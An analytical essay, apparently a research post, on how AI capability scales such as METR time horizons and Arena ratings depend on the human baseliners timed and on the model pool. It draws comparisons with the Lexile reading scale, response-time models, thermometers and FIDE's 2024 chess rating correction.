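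Stenner's group needed to know how hard a text was without testing anyone on it. They took 262 questions that about 3,000 pupils had tried and found an equation that predicted each question's difficulty from sentence length and word rarity. A computer could then rate any prose. They fixed the scale with two anchors, much as Celsius uses freezing and boiling water. First-grade primers were set at 200 and an encyclopedia at 1200. One Lexile is a thousandth of the distance between them, and zero lies 200 Lexiles below the primers.

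A Lexile score predicts how well someone can read a text. A reader at 600 Lexiles should understand 75% of a text at 600 and 90% of a text at 350. That 250-Lexile difference triples the odds of understanding, the same change in odds as 191 points on the Elo scale. The Lexile scale also lets us compare tests that have no questions or pupils in common. Across nine standard reading tests, the computed difficulties had an average correlation of 0.84 with the observed ones. METR wants to make the same kind of comparison between models whose abilities are too far apart for them to take the same benchmark.

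Stenner accepts that a score on an absolute scale is less precise than the best relative comparison. Time horizons have the same weakness, since their level is much less certain than their growth rate.

*Assessing the Lexile Framework* (White and Clement, 2001) reports the views of five experts whom the US Department of Education asked to review the framework. One of them called it "exceptional in the psychometric care with which it has been developed", and the panel knew of no substantially better indicators. But the panel also found that scores could be off by almost a school grade. It noted that rare words are not always difficult, that shortening sentences can make them harder to follow, and that the Lexile equation ignores context.

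The panel's doubts about second-language readers are the most relevant to AI. Someone whose first language is Spanish or French may recognise "edifice" and "malnutrition" but not "mop" or "turnip", because the long words have Latin roots and the short ones rarely appear in language textbooks. For these readers, the equation can get the order of difficulty wrong.

A task that takes people longer can be easier for a model. Kwa and colleagues modified a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents. They gave the files meaningless names and removed the report's name from the question. The time people needed rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact name in the question, which differed slightly from the name in the files, and then guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely. This is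 only one task, and overall human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in average success rates. Still, METR calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how hard tasks are for models.

Human time also has no equivalent of the Lexile equation, which gives the same answer to anyone who runs it on a new text, so METR has to find people and time them again to measure a new task. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks in the newer suite and relied on an expert's value for those.

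Stenner considered building a scale from a standard test question, as merchants once used a standard ounce, and warned that such a scale would depend on protecting the standard from change. METR's standard is the working speed of a particular group of people. In their checklist for such scales, Nguyen and Fithian ask whether human time has an objective meaning that is the same for every task, but they assume that it does and test other items.

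Stenner's test of an absolute scale is whether different developers, each writing their own questions, get the same score for the same person. The equivalent for time horizons would be for another organisation to write its own tasks, time its own baseliners and also find that o1 has a time horizon of about 39 minutes.

Early thermometer makers had a similar problem, which Filan described to Rein on AXRP. They needed something that was always at the same temperature, but had no reliable thermometer to check it with. Some proposed the hottest day of summer. Boiling water was better, but its temperature varied too, and they eventually found that the steam was steadier. Human time would be similarly steady if a new group of skilled people took about as long on METR's tasks as the first group did.

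## The case that human time is also relative to the people timed

In an August 2026 post on measures of AI, Gregory Lewis argues that a task has a duration only relative to the people who attempt it. In Lewis's view, a two-hour METR task could easily have been a one-hour task if METR had hired abler people, or a four-hour task if it had hired less able ones, and neither result would have been wrong.

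Lewis can recall the 12-times table much faster than a child who is still learning it could work out the answers. But an exam question for doctoral students in mathematics might take Lewis weeks with the textbooks. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability:

$$\text{time} \propto 10^{\,\text{difficulty} - \text{ability}}$$

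### The lognormal response-time model

Psychologists who study tests already use a formula of this kind. Van der Linden (2009), in *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*, derives it from the ordinary definition of speed. Speed on a road is distance divided by time, so speed on a task is the amount of labour in the task divided by the time it takes. A task with labour $L$ therefore takes a person with speed $V$ a time of $L/V$. Actual times vary around this value and sometimes run very long, so van der Linden takes logarithms and adds a normally distributed error:

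$$\log T_{ij} = \log L_i - \log V_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

This is the lognormal response-time model, where $i$ is the task and $j$ is the person. *A lognormal model for response times on test items* (van der Linden, 2006) tested it on an aptitude test for the US armed services and found an excellent fit, while a model with normally distributed times did not fit the long tail.

A task can involve more labour without being much more difficult. Adding 375, 229, 58 and 79 involves more labour than adding 375 and 229, but someone who can do the short sum will have little trouble with the long one. If one person takes 9 seconds over the short sum and another takes 13 seconds over the long one, the second person may well be the faster worker.

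We can't determine the absolute amount of labour in a task from the times, because doubling the labour in every task and the speed of every person would leave all the predicted times unchanged. Elo ratings have the same shift invariance, and in both cases the zero point is set by convention. *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items* (van der Linden, 2005) sets the average log speed of the people tested to zero, so a task's labour becomes the time it takes an average member of that group. Ability also needs a convention for the size of its unit, but speed doesn't, because its unit comes from clock time.

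METR's human times work in much the same way. Taking the geometric mean of several people's times is the same as averaging their logarithms, so with enough people the errors cancel and the human time of task $i$ is

$$\log t_i = \log L_i - \log V_G$$

where $V_G$ is the typical speed of the baseliners. The zero point of the time horizon therefore depends on how fast METR's baseliners worked.

### A group that is faster by the same factor on every task

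If METR timed a second group who were $k$ times as fast as the first, the logarithms of the human times and of the time horizons would all fall by $\log k$:

$$\log h' = \log h - \log k$$

If the people timed are twice as fast ($k = 2$), o1's time horizon drops from 39 minutes to about 20. In the conversion $\log_2 h = a + R/c$, the offset $a$ falls by $\log_2 k$, which is 1 in this case. If each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to 120 rating points ($c = 120$), adding 120 points to every rating would lower $a$ by the same amount.

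Lewis expects roughly this pattern, in which different groups attempting the same tasks produce curves of the same shape, offset from one another. Lewis thinks the offsets would make the absolute values unreliable but probably wouldn't matter much for the general trend.

The trend is only reliable if the same mix of people times the short tasks and the long ones. Suppose one group times every task up to an hour, and a second group, twice as fast, times every longer task. A task that would take the first group four hours then enters the suite as a two-hour task. If time horizons rise from one hour to four on the first group's scale, they appear to have doubled once instead of twice. Lewis expects this problem to make it very hard to extend the existing scale to new, longer tasks.

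### A group whose advantage grows with task length

A faster group need not be faster by the same factor on every task. The last column below describes a group that takes $t^{0.8}$ minutes on a task that takes the first group $t$ minutes. The two groups are equally fast on one-minute tasks, and the last group's advantage grows as tasks get longer.

| First group | Twice as fast on every task | Advantage grows with length |
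| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 min | 30 s | 1 min |
| 16 min | 8 min | 9 min |
| 1 h 4 min | 32 min | 28 min |
| 4 h 16 min | 2 h 8 min | 1 h 24 min |
| 17 h 4 min | 8 h 32 min | 4 h 16 min |

Two models with time horizons of 16 minutes and 4 hours 16 minutes on the first group's times are four doublings apart, and they would still be if the people timed were twice as fast on every task. But on the times in the last column, they are 3.2 doublings apart.

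In general, if the new times are $t' = A\,t^{\gamma}$, substituting them into METR's curve gives

$$h' = A\,h^{\gamma}, \qquad \beta' = \frac{\beta}{\gamma}, \qquad a' = \log_2 A + \gamma a, \qquad c' = \frac{c}{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.8$, switching to the new times changes the unit as well as the zero point. A doubling of human time that was worth 120 rating points on the first group's times is worth 150 on the new ones. If time horizons doubled every 6 months on the first group's times, they would double every 7.5 months on the new ones.

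Hilton's argument requires a slope $\beta$ of 1. A slope of 0.8 on the first group's times becomes a slope of 1 on the times in the last column, so the argument can't be exactly right for both groups. It assumes that the number of draws for a task is proportional to its human time, which can't be true for both sets of times because they aren't proportional to each other.

The factor could grow or shrink with task length. An expert avoids wrong approaches, which may waste more time on a long project than on a short fix. But an expert who already knows a codebase also saves the time a newcomer spends learning it, and that saving may matter less as the task gets longer. Neither can speed up the parts of a task spent waiting for a program to run.

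ErnestScribbler could not test for a bias in which faster baseliners get the longer tasks. Such a bias would also stretch the scale. It would make $V_G$ rise with $L$, so the formulas above would apply even if each person's advantage were the same on every task.

Psychologists disagree about whether the basic formula should allow for such differences. *R-package LNIRT for joint modeling of response accuracy and times*, which describes software for analysing test results, multiplies the person's speed by a number $\phi_i$ that belongs to the task:

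$$\log T_{ij} = \lambda_i - \phi_i\,\zeta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the log labour and $\zeta_j$ is the log speed. If $\phi_i$ is the same for all tasks, a faster group only shifts the scale. If $\phi_i$ rises linearly with $\lambda_i$, a faster group both shifts and stretches the scale. If $\phi_i$ varies for reasons unrelated to length, some one-hour tasks become 20-minute tasks and others 50-minute tasks, and no choice of $a$ and $c$ can fully correct the difference.

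Becker and colleagues argued that van der Linden's formula almost never holds in practice because it lacks this extra number. In *On the Choice of Parameters for the Lognormal Model for Response Times* (2024), van der Linden replied that they had misrepresented the model, and that the extra number spoils the meaning of speed and labour. His objection is reasonable if the aim is to give each person a single speed. But for time horizons, we need to find out whether one group has a single speed relative to another.

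### Whether abler people are faster

Lewis treats speed and ability as a single variable because they tend to rise together. Van der Linden treats them as separate, and the evidence from tests is mixed. The correlation between speed and ability was 0.30 on an American accountancy exam and 0.04 on a military arithmetic test. It was −0.25 on the quantitative part of the GMAT, a business-school entrance exam, and −0.65 on a test of knowledge of the natural world. Van der Linden's explanation is that able people manage their time better, hurrying when the limit is tight and slowing down when there is time to spare.

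The zero point of the time horizon depends on how fast the baseliners work, so hiring more skilled baseliners would lengthen the time horizons if they worked more carefully and took longer. That seems unlikely for most of METR's longer tasks. A question on the accountancy exam took about a minute on average, while a programming task can last all day and gives a skilled person many more chances to save time. But the tests show that the same people can take different amounts of time depending on how they trade speed against accuracy. The zero point therefore depends on who the baseliners are and on their pay, instructions and time limits.

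### Linear growth in ability, and thermometers

If time grows exponentially with difficulty, exponential growth in time horizons could be linear growth in ability. Let $D$ be the difficulty of the tasks that a model completes half the time, and $A_G$ the ability of the people timed. Lewis's formula then gives

$$\log_{10} h = D - A_G + \text{constant}$$

A steady rise in $D$ produces an exponential rise in $h$. The group's ability is a constant subtracted from every model's score, so changing it moves the zero point without affecting the growth rate.

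Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If we measured capability in minutes, the step between them would be larger than all the progress before it, which is partly why Lewis prefers the linear reading. That comparison counts progress from zero minutes, but on a logarithmic scale the step is only 1.3 doublings. The conversion uses the logarithm, so it works equally well whether "true" ability is linear or exponential.

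Lewis's comparison with early thermometers bears more directly on the zero point. Mercury and alcohol don't expand in quite the same way, so thermometers made from them disagree systematically. Thermometer makers could check their instruments against freezing and boiling water, but Lewis sees very few external anchors like these for AI. For human time, an equivalent would be a set of tasks that take everyone the same amount of time. Without one, two groups might agree on one-minute tasks and still disagree by a factor of four on 17-hour tasks, as in the table above.

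### The reply

METR accepts that the level depends on the people. In January, one of the original paper's main authors acknowledged in a note on the limitations of time horizons (METR, 2026) that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's baseliners. Different conventions could also change the time horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. For example, using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would raise the average human time by about 25%. According to the note, consistency mattered most.

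Even so, minutes have a meaning that rating points lack. Although the choice of group is a convention, the time that group takes is a fact that another organisation could check by hiring similar people and timing them.

The usefulness of this check depends on how precisely METR describes the group. The note describes them as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Two organisations could follow that description and hire people who differ in speed by a factor of two. Lewis also points out that METR recruited whoever was conveniently available. For others to reproduce the reference group, the description would also need to cover experience, familiarity with the tools, pay and time limits.

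METR's other defence is that the growth rate matters more than the level, and a constant factor doesn't affect the growth rate. METR adds in the note that even an error that grows with task length would have little effect, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If a faster group's advantage rose evenly from nothing on the shortest tasks to a factor of two on the longest, the 13.3 doublings would become 12.3, and the doubling time would be only 8% longer.

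This defence is weaker for recent models. If the same factor of two built up entirely between one hour and 16 hours, the four doublings in that range would become three, and the doubling time there would be a third longer. According to the note, its author's colleague Tom Cunningham raised a related concern. Most of the longer tasks have no timings from baseliners, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could give a misleading picture of how much progress sped up in 2025.

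### What measurements could settle

Lewis and METR agree that human time is relative to the group timed. Timing more people could show whether one group is faster than another by the same factor on short and long tasks. It would still leave open whether exponential growth in time horizons is "really" linear growth in ability, because that depends on what we mean by ability.

To test how human time depends on the people timed, we would have two groups attempt the same tasks and plot the logarithm of one group's times against the logarithm of the other's. A line with a slope of 1 would mean that changing the group only moves the zero point. Any other slope would mean that the unit changes too, and wide scatter would mean that no simple rule relates the two sets of times.

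Individual times are noisy, so the test needs a fair number of tasks. In its analysis of errors in the human times, METR estimated that the natural logarithm of a single baseliner's time has a standard deviation of 0.78. If a different person made each attempt, the test would need about 20 short tasks and 20 long ones, each timed once in each group, for a twofold change in the groups' relative speed between short and long tasks to be twice its standard error. That is only 80 attempts, but 40 would be on long tasks, and METR already found timing people very expensive.

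## Whether ratings move when the set of models changes

A task's human time changes only when somebody times more people, but the pool of models behind a rating list changes almost every week. The *Leaderboard Changelog* of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) records at least four additions to the text leaderboard in October 2026. Adding a model shifts all the other ratings under some methods of calculation but not others, although people often say it must always do so because ratings are relative.

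### Ten models and a newcomer

Suppose ten models have ratings that average 1000. An eleventh model, truly 400 points better than that average, joins them and starts at 1000 because nobody knows its strength yet.

Under game-by-game Elo, the newcomer's rating is too low at first. The formula predicts that it will beat an average opponent half the time, but it wins 91% of the time. With a $K$ of 4, the step in Arena's early code, it gains about 1.6 points per game at first, and its opponents lose what it gains. The ratings settle once the newcomer is 400 points above the average of the others. The eleven ratings still add up to 11,000, so if the ten now average $x$,

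$$10x + (x + 400) = 11{,}000, \qquad x \approx 964$$

Each of the ten has lost about 36 points without getting any worse. The newcomer takes about 420 games to build a 300-point lead, and the older models' ratings fall gradually throughout.

A Bradley–Terry fit that sets the pool's average to 1000 gives the same result in one step. If the analyst instead fixes the rating of one of the ten as an anchor, the other nine ratings don't change and the newcomer is rated 1400.

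| Method | Average of the ten | Newcomer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Game-by-game Elo | 964 | 1364 |
| Bradley–Terry fit, pool average set to 1000 | 964 | 1364 |
| Bradley–Terry fit, one of the ten anchored | 1000 | 1400 |

The newcomer leads by 400 points in every row, so all three lists predict the same results. They differ only in their zero point, so the newcomer's arrival changes $a$ in the conversion but not $c$. At 120 points per doubling, using the old $a$ after a 36-point drop would give an estimate of 52 minutes for a model whose time horizon is 64 minutes.

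In a centred fit, adding a model rated $d$ points above the average of $n$ existing models lowers each of their ratings by $d/(n+1)$. One strong addition hardly matters in a pool of 100, but the effect of many can be large. If a pool grows from 10 models to 100, and the 90 new models are on average 200 points better than the original ten, the ratings of the original ten each fall by 180 points. That is equivalent to one and a half doublings of the time horizon, or nearly a factor of three.

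When a model leaves, the other models' ratings shift under a centred fit but not under game-by-game Elo. Suppose that the weakest of the ten original models, rated 700, leaves before the newcomer arrives. The other nine average 1033, so a centred fit lowers them all by 33 points. Under game-by-game Elo, the nine ratings stay the same and the departing model's 700 points leave the pool. The same happens in chess, where players seldom retire with the rating they started on.

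Real models lost points in this way during Arena's first two months. In early May 2023, the eight models ranked below vicuna-13b in Arena's first list averaged 978. By late June the pool included GPT-4, and the same eight averaged 899 in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) by LMSYS, the research group that started Arena. Their average had fallen by 79 points.

A moving zero point can't explain all of these changes, though, because it would have shifted every rating by the same amount. Koala-13b fell from 1082 to 992, while stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b rose from 858 to 871. The first list was based on only 4,700 votes, so much of the difference is probably noise. The opponents and questions had also changed.

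### How Arena has set its zero point

Arena at first updated its Elo ratings after each game, and the ratings were unstable. According to LMSYS's *New models & Elo system update* (2023), the researchers tried to find a $K$ that would keep the ratings steady while letting new models rise quickly. They ended up shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders and calculating the ratings from all of them.

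The choice of $K$ can also change the scale. Boubdir and colleagues simulated three models in which A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 75% of the time, so the true distance from A to C is 382 points. Averaged over 100 orderings, the measured distance was 376 points with a $K$ of 16, but only 267 with a $K$ of 1, because the steps were too small to move the ratings far enough from their common start. A conversion fitted to the ratings with a $K$ of 1 would have too small a value of $c$, and changing the zero point would not correct it.

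In December 2023, with more than 130,000 votes, Arena switched from game-by-game updates to a Bradley–Terry fit. LMSYS said Arena didn't need game-by-game updates because it has every vote in one place and most of its models never change. It also said the old method had overstated the uncertainty in the ratings. The new fit counts a tie as half a win and half a loss.

After the switch, Arena had to choose a zero point, and its published code has not always set it the same way. One version from after the switch shifts all the ratings by the same amount so that LLaMA-13B, an early model from Meta, has exactly 800 points. (It had 826 in June 2023, under the old method.) If LLaMA-13B is missing from the votes, the code skips this step, so the zero point would jump on the day LLaMA-13B dropped out of the data, even if nothing else had changed.

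The blog post *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (August 2024) reproduces a version from Arena's notebook that has no anchor. This version multiplies each model's fitted coefficient by 400 and adds 1000. The coefficients start at zero, and each vote raises one and lowers another by the same amount, so they sum to zero and the ratings average 1000. This is the centred fit from the example, and adding a strong model lowers the other models' ratings.

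LMArena, the company that grew out of the project, computes the current leaderboards with a package called Arena-Rank. Its announcement of the package includes a short example fit that names no anchor model, and LMArena doesn't say there whether the live site applies one afterwards. Anyone who fits a conversion to today's ratings would therefore be unwise to assume that the zero point will stay fixed.

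In a technical post on an extended version of the fit, Arena calls multiplying by 400 and adding 1000 "a purely cosmetic transformation". That is true for ranking models, but the transformation matters for a conversion because the 1000 becomes part of $a$.

Even the same votes and the same code can give slightly different numbers. In 2024 the user eduagarcia reported in *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook* that Arena's notebook did not quite reproduce the ratings on its website. Arena replied that the gap came from numerical error in the program that searches for the best-fitting strengths.

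### What can still move an anchored rating

An anchor fixes one model's rating. Every other model is rated relative to the anchor, and its rating can change even if both models stay the same.

The most obvious cause is a change in what visitors ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited 243 models from 42 companies and laboratories, using about two million comparisons on Arena. Some of its authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. The audit found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to almost 16% by December 2024. If a model's lead over the anchor were 100 points larger in Russian than in other languages, the increase in Russian prompts alone would add about 15 points to its rating when calculated from current votes.

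Arena also changes where its votes come from. LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations from before and after the launch of a new site in May 2025, partly to study how the data had changed. According to Arena, a larger change began in March 2026, when it started turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two random models. It began counting those votes on 12 May. The new battles have longer and harder prompts, with more coding. Arena found that their votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat, so it added terms to the fit to remove both biases.

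Votes from these chats are never ties, because Arena discards a battle if the visitor skips the vote. This could stretch the scale. Suppose A wins 50% of battles against B, loses 20% and ties 30%. Counting ties as half a win gives A a score of 65%, a lead of 108 points. If the visitors who would have called a tie skip instead, A wins 71% of the remaining votes and leads by 159. A wider gap between the same two models means a larger $c$, and holding an anchor fixed doesn't prevent this.

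Changes to the scoring can move ratings overnight. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024) introduced style control, which tries to separate what an answer contains from how it looks. The fit gets extra terms for differences in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and list items:

$$\text{log-odds}(A \text{ beats } B) = \theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k x_k$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the strengths on a log scale, $x_k$ is the difference between the two answers in feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ measures how much voters reward that feature. If a model gains 40 points relative to the anchor because its answers are long and neatly formatted, the extra terms account for those points and its rating drops by 40. When LMSYS applied the control to hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place and Llama-3.1-405B rose to third.

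Style control later became the default. By August 2025, Arena was announcing an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit as an exception for its search leaderboard, where style seemed to work differently. A series of ratings that spans such a change combines two different scales, and the change shifts each model's rating by a different amount.

Arena has often made smaller corrections since then. In July 2025 it strengthened a filter against repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes, and another against prompts that try to get a model to reveal its name. In September it began excluding users with anomalous voting patterns. In January 2026 it applied its filters more consistently to all votes, which changed the rankings very little. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards from votes cast since July 1.

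The effect of uneven sampling is harder to judge. If the Bradley–Terry formula were exactly right, showing one model more often than another would only make its rating more precise. But some results can't be explained by giving each model a single strength, such as when A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. The ratings then depend on which opponents each model meets most often. For example, suppose A leads B by 100 points in direct votes and leads C by 200, but B and C are level. With B anchored at 1000, A is rated near 1100 if it mostly meets B and near 1200 if it mostly meets C.

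Singh and colleagues found that LMArena sampled some models far more often than others. A model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for one from Reka, a smaller company. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* confirms that the site shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because visitors prefer it.

Since July 2025, the fit has weighted each battle in inverse proportion to how often battles of that kind appear. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's April 2026 policy, says that the scores therefore remain unbiased however the battles are sampled. That seems right for the mix of opponents, provided the pairs have met often enough. But weighting can't supply votes between models that never met, or show how an old model would do on this year's prompts.

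### What happens when models retire

Arena never pairs new models with most of the old ones, because it takes old models out of battles. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had cut the sampling of 205 of the 243 public models to almost nothing without announcing it. Arena's own list of retired models had 47 names. Arena retired 88% of models with open weights and 89% of those with open code, compared with 80% of proprietary models.

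To see how retiring a model affects a ranking, the researchers simulated battles between four models, A to D, on two kinds of task. The battles ran in two phases of 1,000 each. Most battles in the first phase used one kind of task, and the second phase shifted towards the other. In one version all four models stayed to the end, and in the other, model D retired after the first phase. In the final rankings, A and D ranked lower when D retired early, and B and C ranked higher.

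This shows that retiring models can distort a ranking, but the simulated models were extreme. B beat D 90% of the time on the first kind of task and 20% on the second, so it went from 382 points ahead to 241 behind. For few pairs of real chatbots can the gap change that much from one year's prompts to the next. It's also debatable whether the ranking without retirement is the "true" one, as the paper assumes, because it averages over old and new tasks in proportions the researchers chose.

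LMSYS had run into this problem on Arena in 2023. When it separated the two versions of GPT-4 in its data, the March version, which had left Arena in June, had 1201 points and the June version had 1152. That gap implies a 57% win rate for the March version. LMSYS considered three explanations: visitors or their prompts had changed since June, the March version had never been compared with the newer models, or people simply preferred it. LMSYS then put the March version back into battles. After 1,000 new votes it was still doing well, which is evidence against the first two explanations, though 1,000 votes can determine a rating only to within about 20 points.

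The worst case for the zero point is a pool that splits into two groups with no votes between them. Each group then has its own zero point, and an anchor in one group gives no information about the level of the other. The same happens if one group wins every battle against the other, since the best-fitting gap is then infinite. Singh and colleagues warn that retiring many models could cause this on Arena.

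Comparisons linking old models to new ones are more likely to be sparse than missing altogether. If the anchor is a model from 2023, its distance from a 2026 model is estimated through a chain of comparisons between models that were available at the same time. If each link has an independent error of 5 points, a chain of nine links has an error of 15 points. Any new filter or weighting that changes the old votes also changes the anchor's estimated distance from every other model. Because the anchor's rating is fixed, the ratings of all the current models shift instead. Holding several models fixed would spread this risk.

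In August 2025, Arena explained that its rating fit still includes battles against models no longer on the leaderboard, because those battles give information about the models that remain. Under its current policy, Arena also promises to publish a list of every model retired from battles, which was one of the demands in *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

### Private testing

A company can test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous labels, see the results privately and decide which one to release. Singh and colleagues found 27 such variants from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March. They argue that choosing the model with the best score inflates its rating, because the highest of several noisy measurements is on average too high.

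The size of the effect depends on how much the variants' scores differ. The paper simulated it by drawing scores around an average of 1200, but the reported results are inconsistent. The summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20.

LMArena replied that the spread in this simulation was arbitrary and unrelated to Arena. It estimates the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. Luck alone would produce about that much. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of roughly 6 points, and the best of 50 identical variants should score about 14 points (2.25 standard errors) too high. Ties make the votes a little less noisy, which brings the figure closer to 11.

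Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real site by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. As LMArena pointed out, each score had an uncertainty of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097. That 38-point gap is harder to attribute to chance, and some of it probably reflects voters' preference for one version over the other.

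The two sides are partly talking about different things, luck and real differences between variants. The effect of luck fades as new votes come in, and the evidence supports LMArena's small number for it. But if Arena's visitors really like some variants more than others, a company that tests more variants finds a better-liked one and keeps that advantage after new votes. LMArena regards this as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025), the software developer Simon Willison objects that Arena skipped over the cherry-picking in its first replies, and asks it to publish how many variants each company tried and how they scored.

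A lasting advantage of this kind is a bigger problem for a conversion than a lucky score. Visitors may prefer one variant for its tone or formatting, which would raise its rating without lengthening the tasks it can complete. Llama 4 is an example. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the publicly released version and tightened its rules.

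Training on Arena's data could have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data and compared them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena. With no Arena data, the model beat Llama-3.1-8B 23.5% of the time. With 70% Arena data, it won 49.9% of the time, a gain of about 200 rating points. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, went from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objects that an AI judge rather than human voters decided these comparisons, so the size of the gain may not carry over to the site. But the experiment shows that a model can improve on Arena's kind of prompts without improving on MMLU.

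None of this moves other models' ratings much. If one model in a centred pool of 100 is rated 11 points too high, the others are each rated about a tenth of a point too low. Almost all of the error is in the rating of the model that gained from the selection. In a conversion between ratings and time horizons, that model would sit off the line, but the line would hardly change.

Arena still allows private testing of several variants. Since September 2025 it has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until the model has enough votes from after its release. This addresses the luck that can inflate the score of the best variant. An analyst could leave preliminary scores out of a conversion.

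### Reading a falling rating

In a centred pool, every model's rating falls when better ones arrive, even if it is a downloaded model whose weights haven't changed. *Arena AI Model ELO History*, a website that charts Arena's ratings, presents falling lines as evidence that companies have quietly made their models worse. Companies do sometimes change a model behind the same name, but a falling rating alone doesn't show that they have.

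The chart can also hide most of a real decline. A Bradley–Terry fit assigns a model a single strength across all its votes. Suppose a model receives 20,000 votes, gets worse by 50 points, and then receives another 2,000 votes. Its rating falls by only about 5 points, because most of the votes came before the change.

Such claims can be checked because Arena has released every leaderboard it has published, with dates and, where they exist, separate versions for style control. Arena reports that the average rating of the top five text models in that history rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500 almost three years later. If the zero point was sinking during that time, the leaders improved by more than the roughly 500-point rise indicates.

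A good way to check the zero point is to follow a dozen models with public weights through the 2025 and 2026 lists, with the same style control setting throughout, since anyone can confirm that these models' files haven't changed. If they all fell by about 15 points, the zero point would have moved, and adding 15 points back to every rating would correct the conversion. At 120 points per doubling of the time horizon, ignoring that shift would make time horizons about 8% too short. If the gaps between the models widened or narrowed in proportion, $c$ would have changed too. If some models rose and others fell without a regular pattern, changes in the voters or the prompts would be more likely causes, and no new values of $a$ and $c$ would bring all the models back onto the line.

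## Rating inflation and re-anchoring in chess

Chess has a much longer record than Arena of what happens to ratings when the pool keeps changing. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) has used Elo ratings since the early 1970s. It still updates them game by game, without fixing any player's rating as an anchor.

Magnus Carlsen led the FIDE rating list in December 2026 with 2804, his lowest rating since November 2010 according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). The lower rating alone doesn't show that he is playing worse, and the same is true of an AI model whose rating falls.

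### How points enter and leave the pool

As on Arena's early list, players bring their starting ratings into the pool and take their final ones out. Suppose a junior enters at 1200, improves to 1800 and then gives up chess. If everyone has the same $K$, the 600 points come from the junior's opponents, whose ratings are now lower although they play as well as before, which is called deflation. A newcomer who enters at 1800, plays like a 1500 and quits after losing 300 points leaves those points to the other players and inflates their ratings. Older players who decline before retiring also give points back.

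FIDE gives juniors a $K$ of 40, while many adults have 20. A junior gains two points for each one that such an adult loses, so these opponents lose 300 points instead of 600 when a junior rises from 1200 to 1800. But this doesn't help when juniors play each other, as the statistician Jeff Sonas points out in a report for FIDE (Sonas 2024, in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*). Both may be improving quickly, but their games add no points to the pool. Chess Scotland deals with this by giving points to both players when two equally rated juniors draw.

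Some rating floors stop a player's rating from falling below a set level. Anyone who beats a player at that level gains points that nobody loses, which inflates the list. FIDE's floor is instead the lowest rating at which a new player can join the list. It was 2200 for many years, according to Regan, Macieja and Haworth in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, and by 2023 it was 1000. Lowering it opened the list to large numbers of weak and young players.

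### FIDE's 2024 correction

After professional players and officials complained of deflation, FIDE asked Sonas to examine the ratings. Sonas compared five years of results with the scores the ratings predicted. Players with a 200-point lead should have scored 76%, but they scored 68%, which is what Elo's formula predicts for a lead of about 130 points. Players rated 1000 should have scored 8% against players rated 1400, but they scored 19%. Among players rated between 1000 and 2000, real differences in strength were only about 60% of the rating differences.

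Sonas concluded that the ratings were too spread out, and suggested that "downward expansion" described the problem more accurately than "deflation". The size of the unit had changed as well as the zero point.

Some of the shortfall would appear even on a list without drift, because ratings are noisy. A player listed 200 points ahead has probably had some luck, so the true lead is smaller on average. Sonas's comparison over time is therefore better evidence of drift than the results from any one period. Favourites were already falling short of their predicted scores 15 years earlier, and the shortfall grew in each later period.

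Sonas blames starting ratings for rating deflation. From 2010 to 2013, 46% of new players started between 1600 and 1899. Those who started between 1100 and 1199 gained 22 points on average in their first 15 games, while those who started above 2000 lost points, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In later years the most common starting ratings were between 1000 and 1199. These players were underrated from their first game, before they had improved, and took points from established players. Those opponents then became underrated and took points from others.

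The correction took effect on 1 March 2024. FIDE raised every standard rating below 2000 by 40% of its distance from 2000:

$$R' = R + 0.4\,(2000 - R) = 800 + 0.6R$$

FIDE's adjustment raised a player rated 1000 to 1400, one rated 1500 to 1700 and one rated 1900 to 1940. About 350,000 players, or 85% of the list, gained points, according to the Chess.com article *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300,000 players*. The nearly 70,000 players above 2000 kept their ratings. There was some reason for this, since the computer scientist Kenneth Regan told Krunic (2024), in *Interview with Ken Regan*, that results between them showed relatively little of the problem.

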